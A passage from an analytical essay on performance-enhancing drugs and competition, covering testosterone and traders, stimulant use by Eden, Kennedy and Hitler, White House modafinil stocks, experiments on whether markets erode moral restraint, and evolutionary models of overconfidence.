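Researchers who can't take saliva or blood samples sometimes estimate testosterone from body measurements. The most common is the ratio of index finger length to ring finger length, which supposedly reflects exposure to the hormone in the womb. Cueva and colleagues cite a study that linked this ratio to traders' profits and to how long they lasted in the job.

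Finger ratio is a doubtful measure of testosterone exposure before birth. Dreber and colleagues describe research in which neither finger ratios nor testosterone in umbilical cord blood predicted people's economic preferences later in life. *No Evidence for a Relationship Between Hair Testosterone Concentrations and 2D:4D Ratio* found no connection between finger ratios and testosterone in adults' hair. This is weaker evidence against the measure, because adults' testosterone levels need not match their exposure before birth.

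Chief executives seldom give saliva samples, so some researchers use the width of their faces in photographs as a proxy for testosterone and compare it with how their firms behave. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues left out studies that relied only on faces, so their average does not test this measure. Even a reliable link between broad-faced executives and risky firms would not show that testosterone was responsible, because a board that wants a bold leader may pick a man who looks like one. An executive who started taking testosterone at 50 would not benefit from that kind of selection.

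### Why a trader might take it anyway

A drug that increased risk-taking could be worth money to a trader even if it didn't improve his skill. Suppose he gains or loses £1 million a year with equal probability. He gets 10 per cent of any profit as a bonus and pays nothing towards a loss, so his expected bonus is £50,000. If he doubles his bets, it rises to £100,000, although his bank still makes nothing on average. He may believe that testosterone would give him the nerve to take the larger risk.

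If he is wrong, he and any rivals who copy him suffer the side effects for nothing, though a good month will seem to confirm that the drug works. Simply believing they have taken testosterone probably does little for them. In the Canadian trial, men who thought they had received it made slightly lower offers when bargaining, but the difference was about a fifth of what an earlier study had found.

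*The Bull of Wall Street* states that some financial professionals take testosterone to improve their performance, and one of the bankers in Michel's research spoke of hormones as a way to change one's temperament. Neither statement shows how many do so. Prescription records would be a poor guide because they would mix traders who want to perform better with men who have a real deficiency. A survey could use the randomised response technique, as researchers have with athletes and surgeons, but it would also have to ask why people take the hormone, since some traders may use it to build muscle rather than to change how they trade.

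## Heads of government who took stimulants during crises

Some heads of government have taken stimulants while deciding on war and peace. Laboratory tests have mostly found small and inconsistent effects on judgement, but they cannot show what these drugs do to a sick prime minister over several months. Historians therefore have to rely on medical files, diaries and colleagues' memories. To show that a drug changed a decision, they need evidence that the leader was taking it at the time and that he would have decided differently without it.

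### Anthony Eden and Suez

In 1953, two years before Anthony Eden became British prime minister, a surgeon damaged his bile duct during a gall bladder operation, causing repeated infections with fever and severe pain. His biographer D. R. Thorpe found that Eden took more and more painkillers over the following years, as well as amphetamines and barbiturates to counteract their side effects (Stone-Lee, 2006, *Eden*).

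The best documentary evidence comes from the Eden family's papers. Morris (2006), in *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'*, reported that David Owen, a doctor and former foreign secretary, had obtained a document from them in which Eden's physician confirmed prescribing Drinamyl, a pill that combined amphetamine with a barbiturate. The prescription does not show how much Eden took or on which days. Eden gave a rough indication of the timing when he resigned in January 1957, telling the Cabinet that he had needed more drugs, and more stimulants to counteract them, since the crisis began in July.

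The crisis began on 26 July 1956, when the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. By the next day, the British Cabinet had agreed to use force if necessary, and Prime Minister Anthony Eden had told President Eisenhower. In early October, Eden went into hospital with a temperature of 106°F (41°C). About a week later, French officials brought him a secret plan for Israel to invade Egypt, giving Britain and France an excuse to intervene and seize the canal. British officials signed an agreement on 24 October, and British troops landed on 5 November. American financial pressure forced a ceasefire the following day.

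Owen argues that Eden "would not have contemplated such an action if he had been fit and well". The pharmacologist Malcolm Lader told Morris that Drinamyl disinhibits people and can make them paranoid at larger doses. Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister who resigned over Suez, said Eden had shouted down the telephone that he wanted Nasser destroyed. Robert Carr, a former aide, found it hard to believe that Eden's health had not affected at least how he carried out his policy. Peter Tapsell, who had worked for Eden in 1955, remembered him looking calm during furious scenes in Parliament, though Tapsell had no personal contact with him during the crisis.

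There are good reasons to doubt that the drugs explain Eden's hostility to Nasser. Nutting dated the telephone call to March, four months before Nasser took the canal. The Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, also compared Nasser to Hitler. Cook (2021) reports that Eden's bad temper was an old trait, which biographers have traced to his violent father and his experience of war. Eden was also under political pressure. *Anthony Eden*, in the London Review of Books, describes how his own backbenchers taunted him for being weak, and one joked that he invaded Egypt "to prove he had a real moustache".

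Eden did not act alone. Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis* describes the hard line that Harold Macmillan, then chancellor, took with an American envoy, and quotes Cabinet minutes from July in which ministers calmly accepted that their legal case was weak. *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis* finds that many senior ministers joined the secret agreement. In 1958, *The Spectator* called it "unfair and ridiculous" to blame Suez on Eden's illness when his colleagues shared responsibility.

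Owen's argument is more plausible for the secret plan than for the policy as a whole. Eden accepted the plan within days of a dangerous fever, and by his own account his doses had been rising for months. Even Tapsell, who thinks it too simple to blame Eden's health, considers the collusion with Israel a mistake. But the French and Israeli governments agreed to the same plan, and nobody attributes their leaders' decisions to Drinamyl. If Eden's judgement was impaired in October, the fever and lack of sleep could explain it as well as the amphetamine. Some historians also deny that there is much to explain, including Lexden (2016), a Conservative peer, who argues that Eden had little choice but to act.

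### John F. Kennedy at Vienna and in the missile crisis

President Kennedy had constant back pain and Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of several hormones. The historian Robert Dallek examined Kennedy's medical files in 2002 and found that he took as many as 12 medicines at once, and more in times of stress, according to ABC News' *JFK Took Many Drugs for Secret Health Problems*. The medicines included painkillers, barbiturates and Ritalin. The files came largely from Janet Travell, one of his official doctors (*In J.F.K. File, Hidden Illness, Pain and Pills*), so they are not a reliable record of the injections he received from Max Jacobson.

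Jacobson, a New York doctor who later lost his medical licence, gave "vitamin" injections that contained amphetamine. HistoryNet reports that in May 1961 Kennedy asked him to come to Vienna, where Kennedy would have his first meeting as president with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The timing is much clearer than in Eden's case. *A J.F.K. Footnote* (Owen, 2008), a letter to a newspaper editor, cites Dallek's finding that Kennedy had an amphetamine injection 45 minutes before the meeting. Owen thinks Jacobson injected it into a vein, because Kennedy asked that November for a repeat of "the Vienna treatment", which suggests that it differed from the usual one.

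The meeting went badly for Kennedy. He let Khrushchev draw him into an argument about ideology, which his advisers had warned him to avoid, and left shaken by threats over West Berlin. Biographers disagree about how the drug might have contributed. IrishCentral's *For President Kennedy, Dr. Max Jacobson became Dr. Feelgood* quotes Barbara Leaming, who thinks facing Khrushchev "on speed" did not help Kennedy, and Dallek, who suggests he may have flagged as the injection wore off. Kennedy's poor performance is weak evidence for either explanation because it fits both. Khrushchev had also told his colleagues in late May that he meant to force the Berlin question, so he would probably have made the same threats to a sharper Kennedy.

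Owen contrasts this period with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy had handled the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba indecisively in April 1961, two months before the Vienna summit. In October 1961, Hans Kraus, a specialist in back pain, began treating him with exercise. During the missile crisis a year later, Kennedy resisted calls for air strikes on Cuba for almost two weeks, chose a naval blockade and negotiated the removal of the Soviet missiles. Owen attributes much of the improvement to better health and more careful treatment.

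But Kennedy had not stopped seeing Jacobson. In June 1962 his brother Robert was worried enough to have the FBI examine vials of the injections, and History News Network reports that the visits continued afterwards. Owen acknowledges that Kraus was appalled to learn of a few more injections. *The Medical Ordeals of JFK* (Dallek, 2002) lists extra hydrocortisone and testosterone, for Addison's disease, among the other drugs Kennedy took during the missile crisis. Judging by recordings of the meetings, Dallek thinks the medicines did not cloud Kennedy's mind and that he might have been unable to function without them.

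Kennedy may have performed better in 1962 than at Vienna for other reasons. The Bay of Pigs had taught him to distrust confident military advice, and in 1962 he had a committee to argue over the options for days, whereas at Vienna he had to answer Khrushchev on the spot.

### Hitler and his physician

Theodor Morell treated Adolf Hitler from 1936 to 1945 and recorded many of the injections he gave him. In *Blitzed* (2015), the German writer Norman Ohler argues that Hitler came to depend on Morell's drugs, especially the opioid oxycodone, and that they helped him stay confident as the war turned against him. The historian Richard Evans strongly disputes this, and an earlier medical study by Henrik Eberle and Hans-Joachim Neumann concluded that Hitler remained responsible for his decisions. It is also uncertain how much methamphetamine Hitler took, if any. The dates limit what the drugs can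 explain, since Morell first recorded giving oxycodone in July 1943, two years after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union and almost two decades after he set out his aim of conquest in the east in *Mein Kampf*.

### Why a few famous failures prove little

Historians usually look for a medical explanation after something has gone wrong. Suppose 20 leaders take stimulants during crises, and three in ten leaders fail whether or not they take anything. Six of the 20 will fail and 14 will succeed. If historians open the medical files only after failures, they will find the six but miss the 14, so stimulants will look harmful even though they made no difference.

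In a few recorded cases, leaders used stimulants successfully. Winston Churchill had a stroke in June 1953, and that October his doctor gave him an amphetamine before he spoke to the Conservative Party conference. The speech went well and helped him stay in office for another year and a half, though the case is rarely cited as an example of a drug changing history.

Collecting more cases would help only up to a point, because leaders take more drugs when they are ill, in pain or short of sleep, and each of these conditions can harm judgement. To judge Drinamyl's effect on Eden, researchers would need to know what he would have done in the same pain without it. He might have made worse decisions or resigned in August. There are also far too few cases. If stimulants raised the rate of failure from 30 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 350 crises with the drug and 350 without it to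 have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Evidence from within a single leader's career could be more useful. If dated injection records and recordings of meetings both survived, assessors could compare the leader's reasoning on days with and without injections, without knowing which were which. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to say that amphetamine may have made Eden more reckless and Kennedy less steady, but not that it caused the Suez invasion or the failure at Vienna.

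### Did any leader take a drug to match a rival?

There is no good evidence that any of these leaders took a stimulant because he thought an opponent was taking one. Eden wanted to keep working through pain and the side effects of his painkillers. Kennedy wanted relief from pain and exhaustion, and Hitler had many ailments, some probably imaginary.

Kennedy came closest to using a drug competitively in September 1960, when Jacobson treated him before his televised debate with Richard Nixon. Avenue Magazine calls the debate a turning point in the election and reports that Kennedy began calling the doctor regularly afterwards. HistoryNet notes that Kennedy campaigned on youth and vigour, in contrast to the ageing Eisenhower, while hiding illnesses that made him less vigorous than he claimed. He therefore had reason to worry about looking tired. However, some of this story comes from the unpublished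 memoir of Jacobson, who enjoyed being important to a president, and nothing suggests that Kennedy suspected Nixon of taking stimulants.

This doesn't rule out an enhancement race, because a runner in the doping game need not know or care whether her rival dopes. A candidate who takes amphetamine to look fresher than his opponent is in much the same position. But the record doesn't show an opponent finding out and taking something too. Secrecy makes that unlikely, since Kennedy's rivals would have seen only an energetic man. These leaders wanted to get through the day, and none seems to have asked his doctor for something to reduce his fear or sympathy.

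### Modafinil at the White House

The White House Medical Unit is a military clinic that mainly looks after the president and vice-president. In January 2024, the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD Internal Controls Related to Patient Eligibility* reported "severe and systemic problems" at every stage of the unit's handling of medicines. The unit had no pharmacist and no outside oversight, and staff kept handwritten records of controlled drugs that were sometimes wrong or illegible.

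One former staff member told investigators that before big overseas trips the clinic made up packets of the sleeping pill Ambien and of Provigil, a brand of modafinil, often with five tablets to a zip-lock bag. Senior officials collected them or sent an assistant. Another witness said a doctor had asked him to give someone Provigil as a parting gift. Between 2017 and 2019 the clinic ordered 4,180 doses of Provigil and 8,900 of Ambien. Staff may have taken fewer, since the clinic said most of the medicines it stocked expired unused. The figures don't show that any president took modafinil. The evidence suggests that officials used it mainly to cope with travel and lost sleep, with little medical supervision.

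Many of the findings were old when they were published because the White House Military Office reviewed the draft from May 2020 to July 2023. KFF Health News' *VIP Health System for Top US Officials Risked Jeopardizing Care for Soldiers* notes that the inspector general did not make clear whether all the practices had continued. Pentagon health officials accepted every recommendation, including one to put a named organisation in charge of oversight.

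The 2024 review's recommendations have probably been carried out. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) does not include the review in its list of earlier reports with unfinished work as of 30 September 2025, although an undated entry in the federal database of recommendations still lists the main one, on pharmacy procedures, as open. But better stock control would not tell the public what a president takes. In June 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested records of the medicines the unit stocks, and noted that the White House still decides what to disclose about the president's health.

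### Why leaders escape the checks that pilots face

American military pilots who start a new medicine have to tell a flight surgeon, who can ground them. People who handle nuclear weapons undergo continuous screening, and a commander can remove them from duty even for taking a strong painkiller. The president can order a nuclear strike on his own authority but faces no such screening. Kraus reportedly told Kennedy that a man with his finger on the button had no business taking Jacobson's injections, but Kraus had no power to remove him from duty.

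Fitness checks work for pilots because a superior can enforce them and another pilot can take the flight. A president has no superior, and the military doctors who treat him serve under his command. Several former members of the White House Medical Unit told the inspector general that they could not refuse requests from the unit's leaders, and refusing the president would presumably be harder.

The US Constitution allows the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet to declare a president unable to serve, but if he objects, they need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to keep him out. That procedure might work for a president in a coma, though it is far too cumbersome for one who has taken too much of a stimulant on the morning of a summit. Presidents have temporarily handed over power before anaesthesia for a colonoscopy, but only by choice.

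*In sickness and in power* (Smith, 2020) observes that Britain had no clear procedure for replacing an absent prime minister in 1956. When Eden went to Jamaica to recover that November, his colleagues still managed without him for three weeks, arranging the withdrawal from Egypt and repairing relations with Washington. A cabinet can therefore govern without a sick leader, but Eden's did so only after he had left the country.

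Leaders also have a strong motive to hide illness. In 1960, supporters of Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's rival for the Democratic nomination, said publicly that Kennedy had Addison's disease, and Kennedy's campaign denied it. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin faced no election but still delayed disclosing hospital stays in 2023 and 2024. The inspector general found no harm to military operations but concluded that the delays had increased the risks unnecessarily, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *IG Releases Review of Austin Hospitalization* (2025).

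Owen has proposed independent medical examinations for candidates before they take office. Requiring them of every candidate would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose an illness. But the examining doctors would gain influence over who could win an election, and opponents could exploit an ambiguous result. A single examination would also miss anything a leader started taking later. A narrower rule could require the leader's doctor to tell a designated deputy about any drug that might impair judgement. This would work only if the doctor knew about the drug, and Kennedy got his amphetamine from someone outside the official medical team.

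## Whether market competition weakens moral restraint

None of the leaders who took stimulants seems to have wanted to feel less sympathy for other people, and perhaps none needed to. A factory owner who hates employing children may still do it if her competitors do, and feel just as bad about it. If competition makes people act more harshly without changing how they feel, leaders have less reason to harden themselves, and stopping them from doing so would do little for the people they harm.

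### When restraint costs too much

Moral restraint means forgoing a gain because taking it would harm or deceive others. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argues that when an unethical practice cuts costs, competition spreads it even among people who dislike it. Suppose a factory owner sells 100,000 pairs of shoes a year at $10 and spends $9 on each, so she earns $100,000. Hiring children would save her $1 a pair, but she refuses. Then her rivals hire children and the market price falls to $9.20. She now earns $20,000, but could earn $120,000 if she hired children too.

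Refusing to hire children still costs her $100,000 a year, but she is now much poorer, and Shleifer assumes that people who lose income spend less on ethical conduct, as they do on most things. If the price falls below $9, she must hire children or close. If she closes, the industry becomes harsher because an employer who refused to hire children has left it.

Shleifer applies this reasoning to child labour, bribery, executive pay, misleading accounts and commercial activities at universities. Bribes that lower import duties spread easily because they cut a firm's costs and neither the firm nor the official has reason to report them. A company that inflates its reported profits can use its overpriced shares to buy an honest rival. Where senior officials auction off government posts, only candidates who plan to take bribes can afford them. Shleifer does not condemn all these practices, and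 notes that for some families the alternative to child labour is hunger.

He expects moral appeals to work mainly on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, and regulation to work poorly where enforcement is weak. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. Bartling, Valero and Weber found some support for this in a laboratory market, where raising consumers' incomes increased the share of socially responsible products in their purchases. The experiment tested how buyers respond to more money, but not whether economic growth outweighs the pressure on a particular factory owner.

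### A mouse or ten euros

The best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), offered people in Germany a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would have killed them if the experiment had not taken place. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice being killed with gas. The researchers bought and cared for the mice that participants spared.

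In one version of the experiment, 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die, and 46 per cent took the money. In another, 72 people bargained in pairs, with a mouse assigned to each seller. If the buyer and seller agreed on how to split €20, the mouse died; otherwise, neither got anything and the mouse lived. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 72 per cent of these sellers were willing to give up the mouse for €10 or less. When nine sellers and seven buyers traded in a group, the share was 76 per cent.

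Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They found only small differences between the same settings when people traded morally neutral goods, so the result does not simply reflect a general habit of accepting less money in markets. However, *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes the study, reports that 22 per cent of traders in pairs and 24 per cent in the larger market never made a deal.

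In the larger market, the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). The price could have fallen even if nobody's values changed. A seller who would let a mouse die for €3 might get €10 when bargaining with one buyer. With nine sellers and only seven buyers, two sellers must go without a deal, so he undercuts the others and accepts €5. The economist Matthias Sutter and his colleagues varied the number of buyers and sellers in similar markets and found that prices depended mainly on those numbers, not on whether trading harmed anyone.

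### One decision or ten

A more serious problem with the gap between 46 and 72 per cent is that people who decided alone did so once, while the pairs traded for ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price he would accept in any round, so sellers had many more chances to look immoral. Someone who gives in to temptation 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten tries.

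Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from that of repetition. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves, or have the researchers give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some decided alone and others bargained in pairs, either once or ten times. These are the shares who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

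| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced Falk and Szech's result almost exactly when they compared one solitary decision with ten rounds of trading. But when the number of rounds was equal, trading made no significant difference. Repeating the decision did, and the way people were classified explains only part of that effect. Even when the researchers classified people by their median price over the ten rounds, about 57 per cent would give up the donation, whether trading or deciding alone.

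About 40 per cent of those who decided alone ten times named the same price in every round, and they were no more selfish than people who decided once. The rest varied their price. Their most generous choices were also similar to those of people who decided once, but in their least generous round nearly 90 per cent would take the money. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have felt like permission to be selfish in another.

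Trading was not to blame in this experiment, but the result isn't very reassuring about business. A manager who reports profits every quarter is tempted to falsify them each time, and a single false report may be enough to do the damage.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Competition also gives people an argument for doing harm, which economists call the replacement excuse. An arms dealer may reason that if he refuses a customer, another dealer will make the sale. If the chance of that is 90 per cent, refusing costs him the whole profit but prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. The argument can be more than a rationalization, because the dealer may be right about his competitors. An executive who believes that a rival would do the same harm may be willing to do it without taking a drug to blunt her sympathy.

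*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested a similar situation without any trading. Participants decided in groups of eight, and if even one member chose money over the mice, all eight mice died. More people agreed to the killing than when each person decided alone about one mouse. If each of the other seven members had a 46 per cent chance of choosing the money, as in the original experiment, a member who refused would save the mice only about 1.3 per cent of the time and would otherwise give up the money without saving any.

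Few people would steal a purse from an unlocked car on the excuse that the next passer-by would take it anyway. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments on when people act on this kind of excuse, and concludes that the data are consistent with a clear social norm limiting its effect. An earlier version (2017) concluded more firmly that people did not use the excuse where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly where no norm existed. The later wording is safer to rely on. If it is right, the excuse should do most harm where business norms are vague, for example on how favourably a company may present its accounts.

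A norm may also weaken once people have an excuse for breaking it. In *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025), participants chose between money for themselves and lower carbon emissions. Some could tell themselves that another person would consume whatever they gave up, and others that it would go to waste. Danzer and Holzmann found that such excuses affected how common and how socially acceptable people thought selfish behaviour was. The excuses also made selfish consumption seem less morally wrong to them.

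Replacement can increase harm even if nobody uses it as an excuse. In a dissertation experiment, Holzmann (2026) let participants take up consumption that others had declined. Total harm rose, apparently because participants took up what others declined, not because expecting to be replaced made people less willing to decline. If four of ten buyers refuse a polluting product and other buyers take those four items, the pollution is the same as if nobody had refused.

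### When there is a harmless product to sell

Falk and Szech's sellers could not trade without killing a mouse, but real firms can often make the same product less harmfully at a higher cost. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) built this option into a laboratory market with six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Both versions of the product were worth 50 units to a buyer. The harmful version cost nothing to make but took 60 units from a bystander, while the harmless one cost the seller 10 units.

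About 45 per cent of the trades were harmless, and this share was stable over time. If everyone had cared only about money, all the trades would have been harmful. Harmless products sold for more, but the difference was less than their extra cost of 10 units, so buyers and sellers shared that cost. People who faced the buyers' choices outside the market chose the harmless option only slightly more often.

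Adding sellers did not reduce the share of harmless trades, and if anything raised it slightly. Bartling and Weber suggest that the extra competition lowered prices, which left buyers with more to spend on avoiding harm. Shleifer argues that lower prices also make the factory owner less ethical, because they reduce her income. Both effects could occur at once, and which is stronger would depend on whether buyers or sellers decide how the firm behaves.

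In a longer version of the study, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) also compared Switzerland with China. Outside the market, Swiss and Chinese participants showed the same concern for others, according to a seminar announcement from the Tinbergen Institute (2014), but harmful production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. People's generosity outside a market therefore only imperfectly predicts how they will trade in one.

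Whether competition weakens moral restraint depends heavily on what buyers can see. In 2024, the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the strength of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, find that this result fails if buyers know only the average conduct of an industry. In a simplified version of their model, a safer process adds c to the cost of each item, buyers would pay b more for an item made safely, and the firm owner's conscience makes safety worth v to her. If buyers can see what each firm does, she adopts the process whenever v + b is greater than c, however many rivals she has.

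But if buyers judge the whole industry by its average, a firm in an industry of n raises that average by only 1/n of its own improvement. The owner then adopts the process only if v + b/n is greater than c. With b at £1, c at 30p and no conscience, she adopts it in an industry of up to three firms but not in one of four. If her conscience is worth 40p an item to her, she adopts it however many firms there are. In this model, competition weakens the reward from customers but doesn't change the owner's ethics.

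The model differs from Shleifer's on that last point. Its owners trade profit against ethics at a fixed rate, whether rich or nearly bankrupt, while Shleifer's factory owner becomes less willing to pay for ethics as she gets poorer. Shleifer's assumption seems more realistic for a firm close to failure, though a fixed rate may describe a financially secure firm well enough.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

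Findings on whether competition affects moral behaviour may depend on what researchers count as competing and what they count as moral. To measure how much, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design an online experiment on the question. They received 95 designs and chose 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to one of the 45 designs, with or without competition, or about 400 people per design.

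The designs differed widely. In one, people solved number puzzles and reported their own scores for 10p a correct answer, and those in the competitive version got another 70p if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. In another, people positioned sliders on a screen, some of them competing for a £10 prize, and then divided 50p between themselves and a charity. A third gave people symbolic medals for their rank in a coding task, then let them raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

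On average, competition made moral behaviour worse by 0.086 of a standard deviation, and the true average probably lies between 0.027 and 0.144. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person in competition behaved worse than about 53 per cent of people who were not competing. In four designs, dropout rates differed noticeably between the competitive and non-competitive versions, and allowing for this reduces the effect to 0.066.

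The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Of the 45 experiments, seven found statistically significant evidence that people behaved worse under competition, two found that they behaved better, and 36 were inconclusive.

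This spread limits what a single experiment can show. A team that ran one design on a million people would know the effect in that design almost exactly, but could not tell whether the design was typical. Huber and colleagues calculate that even with unlimited participants, the result of a randomly chosen design could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.415 worse to 0.246 better. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about competition without either making a mistake.

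By a standard conversion, the gap between Falk and Szech's participants who decided alone and those in pairs is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, roughly seven times the average that Huber and colleagues found. It would be unwise to expect a gap that large elsewhere, even without the problem of repetition. The same caution applies to their critics' results, because the leprosy experiment and the market with harmless products are also single designs. The pooled estimate of a small harmful effect is a better guide than any of these experiments.

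Nobody has found out which features of a design matter most. Other teams' ratings of a design's quality did not predict its result. Huber and colleagues also compared designs by the kind of moral choice, whether winners earned money and whether misbehaving helped people win, but together these features explained only about 6 per cent of the spread in results. Shleifer's argument depends on misconduct giving a firm an advantage, which suggests that the last feature should matter a great deal. But there were so few designs of each kind that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

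The participants were also strangers competing online for small sums, and none of them could go out of business. The study is therefore good evidence that competition alone does little to make people behave badly, but its results may not apply to an owner who will lose her factory unless she copies her rivals.

### Behaviour, norms and character

Three different changes could lead the factory owner to employ children, and they would look alike from outside. If only her behaviour has changed, she hates doing it and would stop as soon as her rivals did. If the norm has changed, she now believes that everyone in the shoe trade considers it acceptable. If her character has changed, she no longer minds, and she may have become colder towards her staff and family.

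Nearly all these experiments measure behaviour over an hour or two at most, which can reveal little about character. In the puzzle experiment, for example, competition added 70p to the reward for a convincing lie, so people might have cheated more because lying paid better, without becoming any less honest. Danzer and Holzmann did measure norms, by asking what people thought others did and approved of. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir also measured a norm, but only to check that people disapproved of taking the leprosy money (61 of the 62 they asked expected others to call it inappropriate). They did not test whether trading changed that view.

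The slider experiment comes a little closer to measuring character, because people competed first and gave to charity afterwards, when being selfish could no longer help them win. In 19 of the 45 designs, the moral choice had no effect on who won. But a person who gives less to charity a few minutes after a contest may just be annoyed at losing. To detect a change of character, researchers would have to follow people for months or years and test them in situations unrelated to the competition. For example, a company could randomly assign some sales teams to pay by rank and others to a flat salary, then a year later offer everyone the same private choice between money and a stranger's welfare.

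If competition weakens moral restraint, a law against child labour may meet more resistance. An owner who still hates the practice should welcome a ban that also covers her rivals, much as Frank's hockey players voted for helmets. An owner who no longer minds it would lack that reason to support the ban and might try to evade it.

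## Whether overconfident, fearless or unempathetic rivals win

An executive has a competitive reason to give up her caution or sympathy only if people without them do better than she does. The many famous conquerors and company founders who seem to have had little of either are limited evidence of this, because most people who took the same risks and failed never became famous. Judging a strategy only by the people who succeeded with it is called survivorship bias.

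Suppose an industry has 200 firms of equal size, of which 100 gamble and 100 play safe. Each year a gambling firm has a 40 per cent chance of doubling in size and otherwise goes bankrupt, while a safe firm stays the same size. After three years about six gamblers remain, each eight times its original size, and they are the largest firms. Someone who studied only the largest firms would conclude that gambling helps firms grow, even though the gamblers' combined size has fallen by almost half.

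### When overconfidence pays

Overconfidence means rating one's ability, knowledge or chance of success higher than the facts warrant. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2011) showed mathematically that it can be an advantage as well as a source of mistakes.

In their model, two rivals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. Each rival claims the prize only if she thinks she is stronger, but she misjudges the other's strength. In the simplest version, she is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it by a fixed amount, e. An overconfident rival also overestimates her own strength by e, and an underconfident one underestimates it by e.

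The overconfident and underconfident players behave differently only when a rival's strength is within 2e of their own. Within that range, if the rival is stronger, the overconfident player challenges half the time and the underconfident player never does. If the rival is weaker, the overconfident player always challenges, while the underconfident player walks away half the time.

Now suppose everyone else is overconfident. When a player is slightly stronger than her rival, overconfidence makes her claim prizes she would otherwise have left. Each is worth r to her, and she has to fight for it half the time, so she gains r − c/2 on average. When she is slightly weaker, overconfidence makes her claim prizes that her rival always claims too, and she loses c. The two situations are equally common, so overconfidence benefits her overall if r − c/2 is greater than c, that is, if the prize is worth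 more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight. With a prize of 100, she gains 80 in the first situation and loses 40 in the second if a fight costs 40, but gains 60 and loses 80 if it costs 80.

Above this threshold, no other level of confidence, including an accurate one, does better in an overconfident population. If the prize is worth less than a third of the cost, underconfidence takes over. In between, overconfident and underconfident people can coexist, and accurate people can hold their own if errors are small. Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the errors followed a bell curve. The threshold fell to about 0.7 times the cost, and accurate self-assessment was stable only at a single point. In both versions, the best level of bias grew with uncertainty about the rival. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect the most overconfidence in unfamiliar situations, such as those involving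 new technologies or untested enemies.

Overconfidence can spread even when it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose the prize is 100, a fight costs 60 and half of all meetings are close matches. If everyone is underconfident, nobody fights but some prizes go unclaimed, and each player can expect 37.5. If everyone is overconfident, each can expect 35. A player still gains by being overconfident in either population, so this is a mild enhancement race.

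### Boldness without the false belief

The model assumes that people claim a prize only when they think they are stronger than their rival. In a commentary on the model, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) point out that a perfectly rational player would not need this rule. She could judge her own strength accurately and still challenge rivals who seem slightly stronger, because the prize is large compared with the harm from fighting. She would behave just like the overconfident player without believing anything false.

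Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, make a related criticism of evolutionary accounts of overconfidence. They distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes, and argue that a biased belief can still lead to the best decision. Researchers also dispute whether real people fit the theory. Jefferson finds evidence against the broader idea that overconfidence evolved for situations where success brings large gains and failure does little harm.

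For a leader, the first criticism matters most. If the rewards go to bold decisions, she can choose to accept worse odds when the prize is large enough, without a drug or self-deception. If she changed her beliefs instead, she would also find it harder to become careful again when the prize shrank.

Looking confident may be a separate advantage, since rivals may back down from someone who seems sure of winning. Johnson and Fowler left this out by assuming that rivals cannot see how confident a player is. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) adds bluffing to a similar game. It describes bluffing as a clear but risky advantage, and says overconfidence could harm the person who has it.

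### Hawks and doves

Biologists often study such contests with a simpler game, in which a hawk always fights for the prize and a dove gives way to anyone who fights. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and the loser of a fight loses 40 points through injury. Two hawks each win half the time, so each averages half of 10 minus half of 40, or −15. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves average 5 each.

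| | Her rival is a hawk | Her rival is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| She is a hawk | −15 | 10 |
| She is a dove | 0 | 5 |

Hawks do well while they are rare, because they mostly meet doves. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk can expect 10 − 25p and a dove 5 − 5p. Both get 3.75 when p is 25 per cent. If the share of hawks rises above that, doves do better and the share falls again. In a population of only doves, each would get 5, but the first hawk to appear would get 10.

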